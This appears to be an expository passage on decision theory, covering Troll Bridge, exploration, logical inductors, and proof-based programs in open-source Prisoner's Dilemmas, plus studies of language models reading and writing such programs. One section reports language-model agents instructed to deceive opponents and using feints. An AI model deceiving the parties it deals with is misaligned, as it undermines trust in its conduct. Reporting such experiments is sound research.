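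In the Smoking Lesion, the correlation between smoking and cancer is given, whereas in Troll Bridge the agent derives the link between crossing and the bridge blowing up from its own code. The proof it uses is valid only because the agent would act on it.

Demski has defended evidential decision theory against many examples of this kind, but says that those defences fail here. One common defence is that a smoker can feel the craving that the lesion produces, so lighting a cigarette tells them nothing more about the lesion. At the bridge, the agent would instead notice that the first line of its code did not apply, so the fault is absent. But the agent is already certain that it crosses only through that line. If it also learns that the line did not apply, it gives crossing probability 0, and the expected utility of crossing is undefined again.

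### From the chicken rule to random exploration

It seems that the agent could settle the matter by crossing once to see what happens. Learning agents often include a step for this purpose, called exploration, in which they occasionally pick an action at random. Demski argues that exploration is a close relative of the chicken rule, and gets from one to the other through a series of small changes:

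- **Chicken rule:** if the agent proves that it won't take an action, it takes it.
- **Zero probability:** if the agent gives an action probability 0, it takes it. This is the same rule as before if the agent gives probability 0 to exactly those statements that its logic refutes.
- **Low probability:** if the agent gives an action a probability below some small number ε, it takes it. An agent has little experience of actions it hardly ever takes, so its beliefs about them are likely to be poor.
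- **Random exploration:** with probability ε, the agent takes an action at random. The randomness now comes from outside instead of from the agent's own probabilities.

Each of these rules keeps every action possible so that the agent can form sensible beliefs about it. Each rule also makes the agent act for some reason other than thinking the action is a good idea, and the troll punishes acting for such reasons. For an exploring agent, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or if the agent's logic is inconsistent.

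The agent now faces the bridge repeatedly. Suppose it can prove that crossing in a certain round yields −10, but it crosses anyway. It can also prove that staying yields 0, so it didn't cross to maximize expected utility. Either it was exploring or it had assigned probability 0 to crossing, and the bridge blows up in both cases. So if the agent can prove that crossing is bad, then crossing is bad, and by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing is bad.

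The agent can't learn from experience that a deliberate crossing would be safe, because it crosses only when it explores, and the bridge blows up every time.

### Plain reinforcement learners

A typical reinforcement learner estimates the value of each action from the rewards it has received. It doesn't prove anything about its own code and doesn't need a chicken rule, but it does explore, and a troll can punish it for exploratory crossings. If its initial estimate of the value of crossing is low, it will cross only when exploring, and the punishments will keep the estimate low.

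Demski nevertheless treats this as a different problem, because the outcome depends on the learner's starting beliefs. A learner that initially expects crossing to go well crosses, collects its reward and keeps crossing. In Troll Bridge itself, the agent becomes certain that crossing would cause an explosion, whatever it believed at first.

The learner would fail every time if the troll blew up the bridge unless the agent already had a record of safe crossings. But then no agent could build up such a record, and staying away would be the right response. As Demski remarks, there's nothing wrong with keeping your hand out of a fire that burns you every time. He finds Troll Bridge troubling because the agent could cross safely, but its own reasoning stops it from trying.

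Demski raised the possibility in 2021 that a capable reinforcement learner might still come to reason logically inside its trained model, even though its training algorithm does not. He thought training would probably discard any internal model that failed at the bridge, though this would not explain what the correct reasoning is.

### Logical inductors that cross and then stop

The agents so far know every consequence of their logic, which no real agent does. Logical induction, a method developed at MIRI, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a stock market in which the traders are programs. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. The prices are set so that no efficient trading program with a limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits.

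Demski considers an agent that takes its expected utilities from such a market, occasionally explores, and faces a long series of bridges. According to *Troll Bridge*, the agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, then one day find the Löbian proof and stop crossing. This would be a striking failure, because one short argument would override a long run of successes. The post omits the proof that this can happen.

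A proof sketch does exist for a closely related agent, which Demski described two years earlier in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017, under his forum name, abramdemski). This agent decides in two stages. For problem number n, it first runs the market for only a short time, f(n), which might be the logarithm of n, and uses these early prices to choose a policy. The policy then determines how the agent uses the prices that the market reaches at time n.

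Choosing a policy early helps when knowing more would lead the agent to a worse decision. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor and see whether the closed box is full. Once it knows this, taking both boxes looks better. An agent that chooses early doesn't know this yet, but it can see that predictors reward policies of taking one box, so it chooses such a policy. The same method deals with the 5-and-10 problem and with the honest researcher's request from Soares and Fallenstein.

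Choosing a policy from the market's early prices doesn't get the agent across the bridge. Staying is worth 5, a safe crossing 10 and an explosion 0, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring. Suppose that by time f(n) the market has a proof that crossing yields 0, and that the agent crosses anyway. For large enough n, the early prices reflect the proof, so the agent's chosen policy is to stay. It must therefore have crossed because it was exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the assumed proof then exists. Making f grow more slowly only delays the early market's discovery of the proof. If f stopped growing, the agent might never find the proof, but it would always choose its policy using immature prices.

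### Paul Christiano's doubt

Demski wrote that he had not checked this sketch in detail. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that he didn't believe the argument, though he hadn't thought about it too carefully. He thought the phrase "sufficiently large" and Löb's theorem both had to be handled very carefully. As a test, he suggested a market in which a trader who really wants to cross starts with 90% of the money, and asked what happens when that trader tries.

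Demski replied that it depends on how the market treats proofs. If a price jumps to $1 as soon as someone proves the statement, the proof wipes out the wealthy trader. If the price rises to $1 quickly but not instantly, the delay might block the Löbian argument, though he would be surprised if it did.

*Passing Troll Bridge* follows this up, with payoffs of 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for an explosion and 0.5 for staying. It finds that an agent whose prices jump on a proof probably ends up refusing to cross. The standard form of logical induction appears to allow the same failure, because a trader that buys shares in a proved statement can't lose money, and so the standard rules don't limit how many it buys. The trader can wait for the proof and then order the largest number of shares it can specify, which outweighs all the bets on the other side. A proof that crossing is bad would therefore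 make the agent believe it, as the Löbian argument requires.

The post then changes the rules so that a trader's wealth limits how many shares it can buy or sell at once, even shares of proved statements. It adds a rich trader, the enforcer, that always bets on a successful crossing. The enforcer starts buying whenever the price of that bet drops below 51 cents, and it would spend everything it has by the time the price reached 50.5 cents. As long as its money lasts, crossing looks better than staying, and the agent crosses. Traders betting against the enforcer have to sell at 51 cents or less, and they usually pay out a dollar, since the bridge blows up only on the rare exploratory crossings. They lose money on average, so they should never become rich enough to outbid the enforcer.

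Here, Q can be provable without the agent being certain of it. Even if a proof of the explosion appeared, the agent would still bet that the bridge will hold. The argument therefore lacks the premise it needs to apply Löb's theorem, and no such proof appears.

This answers Christiano's question in favour of crossing, but only for a market built for the purpose, a solution the post calls "horribly hacky". The argument relies on an unproved conjecture that a gambler with worse odds and less money almost never catches up with a richer opponent. It also assumes that news of explosions doesn't reach the market faster than news of safe crossings, and that the enforcer is among the traders from the start. The market is technically not a logical inductor, because some traders can exploit the gap between a proof and the price, but according to the post, every theorem in the original work on logical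 induction still holds for it.

Demski later raised the more general objection that, by ordinary standards of good reasoning, a market that doesn't account for a proof leaves a guaranteed profit unclaimed. Someone improving the agent's beliefs would therefore correct the market, and the agent would stop crossing. He wanted a solution that lets the agent accept every proof and still cross.

### Counterfactuals that a proof does not settle

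In 2021 Demski proposed such a solution. He contrasts two theories of what an agent does when it considers an action. On the inferential theory, the agent treats the action like new information, as evidential decision theory and the proof-based agent do. Demski thinks almost any version of this theory fails at the bridge.

The subjective theory treats beliefs about what would happen if the agent acted as separate beliefs. Eisenstat favoured this theory, and Demski explains it by comparison with probability. The axioms of probability determine which combinations of beliefs are coherent, but not which beliefs are correct. Similarly, there may be no correct procedure for working out counterfactuals, only constraints on them. The weakest constraint is that they must be right about the action the agent actually takes.

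An agent of this kind can prove that crossing implies an explosion and still expect to gain 10 if it crosses. Step 3 of the proof above now fails, since the agent may have crossed because crossing looked better, in which case the troll does nothing and U is 10. The logic can't derive □Q → Q, so it never proves Q.

An agent bound only by the weakest constraint has other problems. Demski argues that whenever its counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, it will accept some set of bets that guarantees it a loss. He also suspects that it can't learn from its mistakes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the open box holds $1, and the closed box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only the closed box. The agent starts out believing that its choice doesn't affect what is in the boxes. It takes only the closed box as an experiment, finds $10, and concludes that taking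 both would have given it $11. Since it didn't take both, nothing it sees can contradict this conclusion.

Demski therefore wants the conditional and counterfactual expectations to agree in practice but not by definition. Suppose both are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. Nobody can exploit the agent, because the two expectations agree. The Löbian argument begins by supposing that there is a proof of Q. Under that supposition, the conditional expectation of crossing drops to −10 but the counterfactual one stays at 10, so the agent would still cross safely. The argument therefore fails, the proof doesn't exist, and the two expectations never actually differ.

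To make them agree in general, he considers bets on what happens if the agent acts, with the stake refunded if it doesn't. Such bets would let the agent learn from Newcomb's problem. But when they are built in the usual way in logical induction, their prices follow any proof of "if the agent crosses, U = −10", which brings back the original failure. He needs bets whose prices don't depend on such a proof, which he calls a radical departure from the usual definition of conditional probability. He had not constructed a working version when he wrote.

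A commenter on *Troll Bridge* objected that an agent ignores conclusive evidence if it has proved that crossing yields −10 and still expects more. Demski accepted this description and said it would fit any solution, because an agent whose expectations entirely follow logical implication fails at the bridge. He added that the agent isn't ignoring anything it has observed. If it has crossed many similar bridges safely, its expectation of 10 is based on experience, and the 5-and-10 problem already gives a reason not to treat implications as counterfactuals.

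A troll could still blow up the bridge whenever the agent's two kinds of expectation differ. Demski answers that this troll would punish any agent that departs from evidential decision theory, and that evidential decision theory doesn't cross, so no agent could pass the test. This reply isn't entirely even-handed, because Demski adapted the troll when critics changed the agent's default action but rules out a troll adapted to his own proposal. The two cases are comparable unless one accepts his requirement that a fair version of the problem must leave the agent some good reason to cross.

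### Cutting the reasoning short

An agent that stopped thinking before it reached the Löbian proof would cross. A commenter proposed giving the agent an extra action, "stop thinking about this", which it would consider at regular intervals. The commenter also proposed letting the agent return to an earlier state of belief when a line of thought turned out badly, and mark that line as forbidden.

Either change breaks the argument at the step where the agent believes a statement because it is provable. Demski thinks the first proposal is hard to time. The proof is short, so the agent may already have found it when it first considers stopping. If it stops much earlier, it won't have had time to form reasonable beliefs about anything. Choosing the right moment in general requires knowing which information will be harmful before having it, which Demski regards as another unsolved problem.

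Demski thinks that returning to an earlier state is worse. An agent that went back to the same state would repeat the same thoughts, so it has to remember something, and from that it may work out what it was supposed to forget. Forgetting can also come too late. Demski imagines a powerful being that rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent has realised that the being does this. An agent that realises this and then forgets can still be punished, and no longer knows how to avoid it.

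A limit on the length of proofs is simpler, and every real program has one. One commenter suspected that it blocks the argument by itself. If □ means "provable in PA", the agent may not have found the proof, so step 3 fails. If □ means "the agent's search can find it", step 3 works, but Löb's theorem in its usual form doesn't apply to a search that can find only finitely many proofs. Demski agreed that the second meaning is the right one and referred to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), which has a version of the theorem for limited searches. He added that the argument then needs extra assumptions, because a limited search isn't guaranteed to find the right proof. A tight enough limit could therefore block the argument, but it would also rule out useful proofs of the same length, and later giving the agent a faster computer might cause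 it to stop crossing.

### Judging advice by its record

The agents above all give proofs a special authority over their decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe agents that don't have to. Such an agent faces an endless series of decisions and listens to a collection of hypotheses. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The agent also makes its own estimate of the reward it will get. It must meet two conditions:

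- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its advice, and the rewards in those tests must have fallen further and further short of the promises.

One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction before every decision. Each hypothesis recommends an action and bids the reward it predicts, up to the amount of money it has. The agent follows the winner's recommendation, and the winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that keeps overestimating rewards therefore runs out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, whose total grows without limit, so even a bankrupt one can eventually bid again.

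Oesterheld and colleagues test the theory on a choice that somewhat resembles a logic bomb. The first option always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this same problem, and 0 otherwise, so any agent that takes it gets 0. An agent that knew all the consequences of its own code would contradict itself, because knowing that it will take the first option makes the second look better. The new kind of agent learns to take the 1/2. A hypothesis that recommends the first option and predicts a reward of 1/2 is always right, while those that predict more for the second option fail every test.

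The paper doesn't apply the theory to Troll Bridge, but one of its theorems is relevant. If an option pays at least a certain amount whenever the agent takes it, and the agent can easily identify the option and the amount, then the agent's long-run average reward is at least that amount. Suppose a safe crossing pays 1, staying pays 0.5 and an explosion pays 0, and the troll acts only if PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, every crossing pays 1, so the agent learns to cross almost every time. A hypothesis based on the Löbian proof can recommend staying and promise 0.5, but it loses the auction to one that recommends crossing and correctly promises 1. Step 3 fails because a proof of Q doesn't lower the agent's estimate for crossing.

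In the auction, the agent tests the winning hypothesis in every round, so choosing an action is the same as testing it. A troll that punishes exploration therefore has no clear way to distinguish it from the agent's other choices. If the troll punished all tests, it would blow up the bridge at every crossing, and the agent would be right not to cross.

The theory guarantees good behaviour only in the limit, so it gives no guarantee about any particular bridge, even if the agent meets only one. The agent also has to keep testing hypotheses that predict large rewards, and it considers only the reward from the present decision, so nothing stops it from running a test that spoils all later decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues entirely leave out the rewards of options the agent does not take, which avoids the problem of logical counterfactuals but means that the agent can learn about a dangerous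 option only by taking it.

### Accepting the loss

Another option is to leave the proof intact and let the agent stay off the bridge. Demski mentions this as a serious option because Troll Bridge may be too hard. The agent then loses the value of a safe crossing whenever it meets such a troll, but he does not expect that to happen often. A case that mattered for human survival might involve alien superintelligences playing tricks on an AI built by humans, which he says is not high on his list of concerns.

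Removing the chicken rule would do more harm than good. It would take away the troll's excuse in the version with probabilities, but it would also bring back the spurious proofs of the 5-and-10 problem, which Demski considers much more common than trolls. He values Troll Bridge mainly as a test for theories of counterfactuals, since a theory that fails it may also fail in complicated situations where the mistake would be harder to see.

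## Programs that defect when they find a proof

Unlike the troll under the bridge, the opponent in an open-source game is a program with payoffs of its own. The usual example is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs from the IndignationBot example (the row program's points come first):

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Program cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
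| **Program defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the players can't see each other's code, each gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 point each. But a program that can read its opponent's code can base its action on it. The simplest example, CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 2 points each, and a player who submits anything else against CliqueBot gets at most 1. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs like this, where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

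CliqueBot's test is fragile. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies such games at Carnegie Mellon University, told Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that an extra space is enough to break it. If one player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate", the two programs defect against each other. Searching an opponent's code for words that suggest cooperation is no more reliable. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs did this, and he remembered the winner as a program that contained such words but defected. A more robust program would try to work out what its opponent will do.

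### Cooperating unless there is a proof of defection

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) define a program of this kind, CUPOD(k), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. The name is short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", and k limits the length of the proofs the program checks.

```
def CUPOD_k(opponent):
    search all proofs of up to k characters for
        "opponent defects against CUPOD_k"
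    if a proof turns up: defect
    otherwise: cooperate
```

CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. The proof system proves only true statements, so CUPOD never exploits an opponent that cooperates. The limit k on proof length matters even against DefectBot, a program that always defects. With k = 10, no proof about DefectBot fits, so CUPOD cooperates and gets 0 points. With k at a billion, which is room for about 200,000 pages, it easily finds a proof, defects and gets 1 point.

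When CUPOD plays against its own copy with k set to a trillion, each copy defects only if it finds a proof that the other will defect. It seems that such a proof would have to show that one copy finds a proof that the other finds a proof, and so on without end. No such proof fits into a trillion characters, so both searches should fail and both copies should cooperate. The question may also be too hard for any proof of that length to settle, in which case the searches would still fail and the copies would still cooperate.

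In fact both copies defect. Let D(k) be the statement "CUPOD(k) defects against its copy".

1. Suppose D(k) has a proof of at most k characters.
2. Both players run the same program, so D(k) is the statement that each of them is looking for. Each search covers all proofs up to that length, so it finds the proof.
3. CUPOD(k) therefore defects, and D(k) is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 follow from the code for every k, so the proof system can prove that if D(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then D(k) is true.
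5. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, D(k) does have a proof of at most k characters once k is large enough.
6. Both copies find a proof and defect, and each gets 1 point instead of 2.

The proof correctly predicts that the opponent will defect. Unlike the spurious proofs in the 5-and-10 problem, it doesn't rely on a conditional with a false premise. Defecting is a sensible response to that prediction, but the prediction is correct only because both copies respond to it by defecting.

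### The mirror image

DUPOC(k), "defect unless proof of cooperation", swaps the two actions. It searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. When DUPOC plays its own copy, both cooperate for large k, as the six steps above show once cooperation replaces defection. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DUPOC does in this case and gave them about five minutes to discuss it. Around 95% said that it defects.

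Löb's theorem guarantees that the search succeeds in both cases, so the outcome depends on what the program does when it finds a proof. CUPOD defects, so the self-fulfilling proof leaves each copy with one point less than mutual cooperation would. DUPOC cooperates, so each copy gets one point more than it would from mutual defection. The default action, which makes CUPOD look kind and DUPOC look suspicious, has no effect here because neither program reaches that line of its code.

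The default does matter when the two programs meet. Critch and colleagues conjectured but could not prove that DUPOC would defect and CUPOD would cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves this for every k, using the symmetry between the programs. DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD looks for a proof that DUPOC defects. Swapping the two actions turns either statement into the other. If the swap also turns every proof into a proof of the same length, both searches succeed or both fail. They can't both succeed, because DUPOC would have proved that CUPOD cooperates while CUPOD defected. So both fail, and each program takes its default action.

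A proof system may treat the two actions differently, for instance by coding one as 0 and the other as 1. To avoid this, Duclaux and colleagues add to PA two symbols for the actions and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Swapping the symbols then leaves the length of every proof unchanged.

The table gives the points that each program earns for large k.

| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against CUPOD | Against DUPOC |
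|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUPOD | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DUPOC | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Critch and colleagues think something similar could happen to human institutions. Two companies may cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, though each would defect if it could predict that the other would. If they opened their books to each other, they could then defect because of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions consider adopting DUPOC-like policies before they reveal their inner workings.

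DUPOC also has a probabilistic version, which searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 80% when q is 90%. Swapping cooperation and defection gives a probabilistic CUPOD, and two copies of it both defect with probability at least 2q − 1.

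### Löb's theorem for programs that halt

Programs that stop searching at some length need the bounded version of Löb's theorem, which Critch proved. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. In the form needed here, the theorem is:

> If PA proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k above some number, then p(k) has a proof of at most k characters for every sufficiently large k.

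The argument follows the proof of Löb's theorem while keeping track of proof lengths. It uses a smaller limit g(k) that grows much more slowly than k but eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the number of digits in k. Let B(k) be a sentence that amounts to "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".

1. Suppose B(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. PA can check that proof and combine it with the definition of B(k) to obtain a proof of p(k). The result is longer than g(k), but for large k it is still shorter than k.
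2. By the assumption of the theorem, p(k) is then true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 establish B(k) for all large k at once, in a single general proof whose length does not depend on k.
4. A proof of B(k) for one particular k only needs a further line that fills in the number. In binary, a trillion takes 40 digits. For large k, the whole proof therefore has fewer than g(k) characters.
5. So p(k) holds for all large k. This argument is also a single general proof, so filling in a particular k gives a proof of p(k) with fewer than k characters.

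Steps 3 to 5 show what is wrong with the intuition about an endless regress. The proof uses one argument about the code that covers every large k, then substitutes the specific value of k, so it doesn't have to follow one copy's search inside another's.

Levine reports that an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found a gap in Critch's published proof in 2026 while checking a related open problem, and that Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July. The results for CUPOD and DUPOC don't depend on the original proof, because Duclaux and colleagues proved the form of the theorem given above for their own version of PA, with Lean checking every step. Critch had assumed that the proof system can verify its own proofs efficiently. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker but sufficient property: if a statement has a proof of a certain length, PA can prove that this proof exists, and the second proof's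 length is at most a degree-16 polynomial in the first's. Proving this property took 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines.

A program that tries strings in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with k, so nobody could run CUPOD this way with a large k. But the argument doesn't depend on the search order, unlike the failures of some agents in the 5-and-10 problem. Critch and colleagues point out that if the search happens to start with the right proof, two DUPOCs cooperate in a tiny fraction of a second. By the same reasoning, two CUPODs would defect just as quickly.

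### Proofs about one's own cooperation

CUPOD behaves better than IndignationBot, which defects even against CooperateBot. CUPOD looks for a proof that its opponent defects, and no such proof exists for CooperateBot because it doesn't defect. IndignationBot looks for a proof of a conditional, which follows from a proof that IndignationBot itself defects.

Even specialists can miss this difference. Critch and colleagues describe a program called DIMCID ("defect if my cooperation implies defection"), which uses IndignationBot's rule with a limit k on proof length. In an exercise marked "easy", they say it cooperates with CooperateBot. That contradicts Critch's own blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 2*. Duclaux and colleagues confirmed that the blog post is right and that, against any given program, DIMCID defects once k is large enough.

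The corresponding cooperative program, CIMCIC, searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and cooperates if it finds one. A false premise causes no harm here. If CIMCIC found a short proof that it would defect, it could prove the conditional in a few more lines and would then cooperate, so the proof system would have proved a falsehood. CIMCIC's rule therefore works much like the chicken rule. For large k, CIMCIC cooperates with its own copy and with DUPOC, and no opponent can exploit it.

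### FairBot and PrudentBot

DUPOC is a bounded form of FairBot, a program that cooperates if PA has a proof, of any length, that its opponent cooperates with it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that two FairBots cooperate even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". Because each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, a proof of A makes B true and a proof of B makes A true. A proof of "A and B" would therefore make "A and B" true, so by Löb's theorem PA proves "A and B". By the same argument, with defection in place of cooperation, two unbounded CUPODs defect even if one of them is rewritten in another language.

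FairBot, like modal UDT, can be expressed in provability logic, so Barasz and colleagues could check their results by computer. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 2 points when defecting would earn 3. To fix this weakness, they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with a copy of itself, but defects against CooperateBot.

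PrudentBot's second test uses PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove.

For programs with a limited search, it is much harder to prove that another program's search will fail than to find a self-fulfilling proof. For each fixed n, PA can prove by a finite check that no PA proof of up to n symbols leads to a contradiction. But nobody knows whether this can be proved in about n symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show that a PrudentBot with search limit k cooperates with a copy of itself only if such short proofs exist. If they don't, two PrudentBots defect against each other because neither can find the proof it needs to cooperate.

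### Simulating the opponent

Instead of proving things about its opponent, a program can run the opponent's code and see what it does. Two programs that simply simulate each other never finish, since each simulation starts another one. Levine describes a remedy, which is to act without simulating in a small share of cases. A simple version looks like this:

```
def SimBot(opponent):
    with probability 5%: cooperate
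    otherwise: run opponent against SimBot and copy its action
```

When SimBot meets its copy, each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the chain has 20 runs on average. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies the next one's action, so both players cooperate. If the first line were "defect", both would defect.

SimBot and its copy therefore always follow their default line, whereas CUPOD and its copy do the opposite. SimBot doesn't act on proofs, so Löb's theorem gives no reason to expect a self-fulfilling proof to override its default. A designer can work out what two copies of SimBot will do by following the simulations to the end.

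The drawback is that SimBot cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time, which reduces its average score in that game from 1 to 0.95. It also has to run the opponent's code, which may be slow. Critch and colleagues report that Oesterheld has argued that simulation takes less computation than proof search, but they think a search that tries the self-fulfilling proofs first could take less than simulation.

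Another way to avoid the regress is to simulate the opponent against a simpler program. In the library of Duclaux and colleagues, TitForTatBot cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot. The simulation always finishes quickly when the opponent does, but a program may treat CooperateBot and TitForTatBot differently. For example, TitForTatBot cooperates with a program called OBot because OBot cooperates with CooperateBot, but OBot defects against TitForTatBot.

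### Twelve programs and their populations

Duclaux and colleagues formalized twelve programs in Lean, including CUPOD, DUPOC, CIMCIC and several simulators. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code over about two months, while the human authors designed the definitions and the statements to prove. Lean checks proofs about what the programs would do, without running their proof searches, which would take far too long. The project settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings, including each program against a copy of itself. The other nine depend on the open question about short consistency proofs.

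The project then used eight of the programs to simulate evolution. Programs met at random, and those that scored above average became more common. If both programs cooperated, each got 2 points, and if both defected, each got 0. If only one defected, it got 3 points and the cooperator lost 1. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every run, usually alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, while CUPOD died out every time.

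Two of DUPOC's pairings in this set are among the nine undecided ones, and the simulation was run on the assumption that the short proofs in question don't exist. Under the opposite assumption, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation stopped. The results also depend on which programs take part, and the simulation included only eight, which were hand-picked.

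In a further experiment, programs received partial information about their opponent's identity. In one setting, a program cooperated if it was at least 80% confident that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When the information removed 47% of the uncertainty, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome. At 48%, a cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it.

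### Language models as readers and writers of programs

Most AI systems don't search for formal proofs before they act. Critch and colleagues argue that their results could still apply to systems that can derive beliefs from other beliefs, represent numbers and computations, and reason about these derivations and the resources they require. They expect highly general reasoners to have these abilities but don't prove a version of the theorem for such systems.

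Language models could at least read the opponent's code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of other players' programs, as a practical alternative to exact analysis. Their reliability in this role depends on how well they predict a program's behaviour from its code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this with 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They gave a model the code of one program and asked it to predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and revealing class names, and 84.2% of the time when they had replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.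 It was therefore not relying mainly on suggestive names. Models were less accurate on programs that act partly at random.

These are 2025 models, and later ones are much better at programming. The task is also easier than predicting CUPOD, because the opponent here ignores the program's code, so the two programs don't have to predict each other. Even so, with an error rate of 12%, a program that defects whenever its reader predicts defection would sometimes defect because of a false alarm, a mistake that CUPOD's formal proofs rule out.

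Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs for games against each other. Two agents based on the model Kimi K2 each wrote a Python program, the programs played ten rounds, and the agents then read each other's code and wrote new versions. Each of the ten separate runs had ten such cycles. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players on a grid can collect their own coins or take the other player's, which makes that player lose points. The researchers told some agents to maximise their own score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

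The agents wrote code that analysed the opponent's program, and they adapted their code from one cycle to the next. Agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not score substantially more than their opponents.

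## Situations that punish an agent for its code

Most programs in open-source games read an opponent's code to predict what it will do, but CliqueBot defects against any code that differs from its own, whatever that code does. In the extreme case, an enforcer inspects every agent it meets and destroys those that run a particular decision theory, X, regardless of what they choose.

No decision theory does best in every situation, because for any theory X, we can imagine an enforcer that destroys agents running X and pays all others a million dollars. In that situation, a program that always picks the first option in alphabetical order does better than X.

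A self-modifying agent may be able to escape such punishment. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, describes a superintelligence that monitors an agent's thoughts and will kill her daughter unless she chooses between two boxes alphabetically, without considering the consequences. A human might be unable to comply, but an AI could add an exception to its code for the hour in which it faces the boxes. Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that choosing alphabetically is more rational than weighing consequences, since the superintelligence simply favours one algorithm. But he would think less of an agent that refused to edit itself under such a threat.

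### What makes a decision problem fair

Yudkowsky calls a problem fair if doing worse on it than other agents shows a fault in an agent's rationality. He proposes to consider "decision-determined" problems. In these, the payoff can depend on the choice the agent makes, or would make, in a decision it actually faces at some point in the problem, but on nothing else about the agent. An agent that reasons carefully and one that chooses alphabetically must therefore get the same payoff if they pick the same box.

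Newcomb's problem passes this test if the predictor is equally reliable for every kind of agent. Its rules refer only to which boxes the agent takes. Robert Nozick's original 1969 version fails because his predictor leaves the closed box empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. Two agents who both take only the closed box can therefore get different amounts because they decided differently.

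A record of past results can't show that a problem is fair. In Yudkowsky's example, vaccine B makes people with one gene ill for a month and people with another gene ill for a day, but by coincidence only people with the first gene have ever tried it. Everyone who has chosen B was therefore ill for a month, and everyone who has chosen vaccine A was ill for a week, so the results appear to depend only on the choice. The test of fairness therefore applies to the mechanism that produces the payoffs. Similarly, if an enforcer punishes agents for running X but has not yet encountered one, its past results will not include any such punishment.

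Causal decision theorists have long complained that Newcomb's problem is unfair. Yudkowsky quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who wrote in 1978 that a predictor who richly rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. In their favor, causal decision theory does as well as any theory on a narrower class of problems, in which the payoff depends only on actions the agent has already taken.

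Yudkowsky answers with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a stranger stranded in the desert, and the stranger promises to pay for a lift after reaching home. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and petrol, and the reward is $100. The driver is selfish and a good judge of character, so he won't rescue a stranger who would break the promise. He cares only about whether the money will arrive, not about rewarding irrationality. Yudkowsky concludes that decision theory can't ignore predictions, because people constantly predict one another. He admits that the realistic case fails his strict test, since some people blush more readily than others and so give themselves away more easily.

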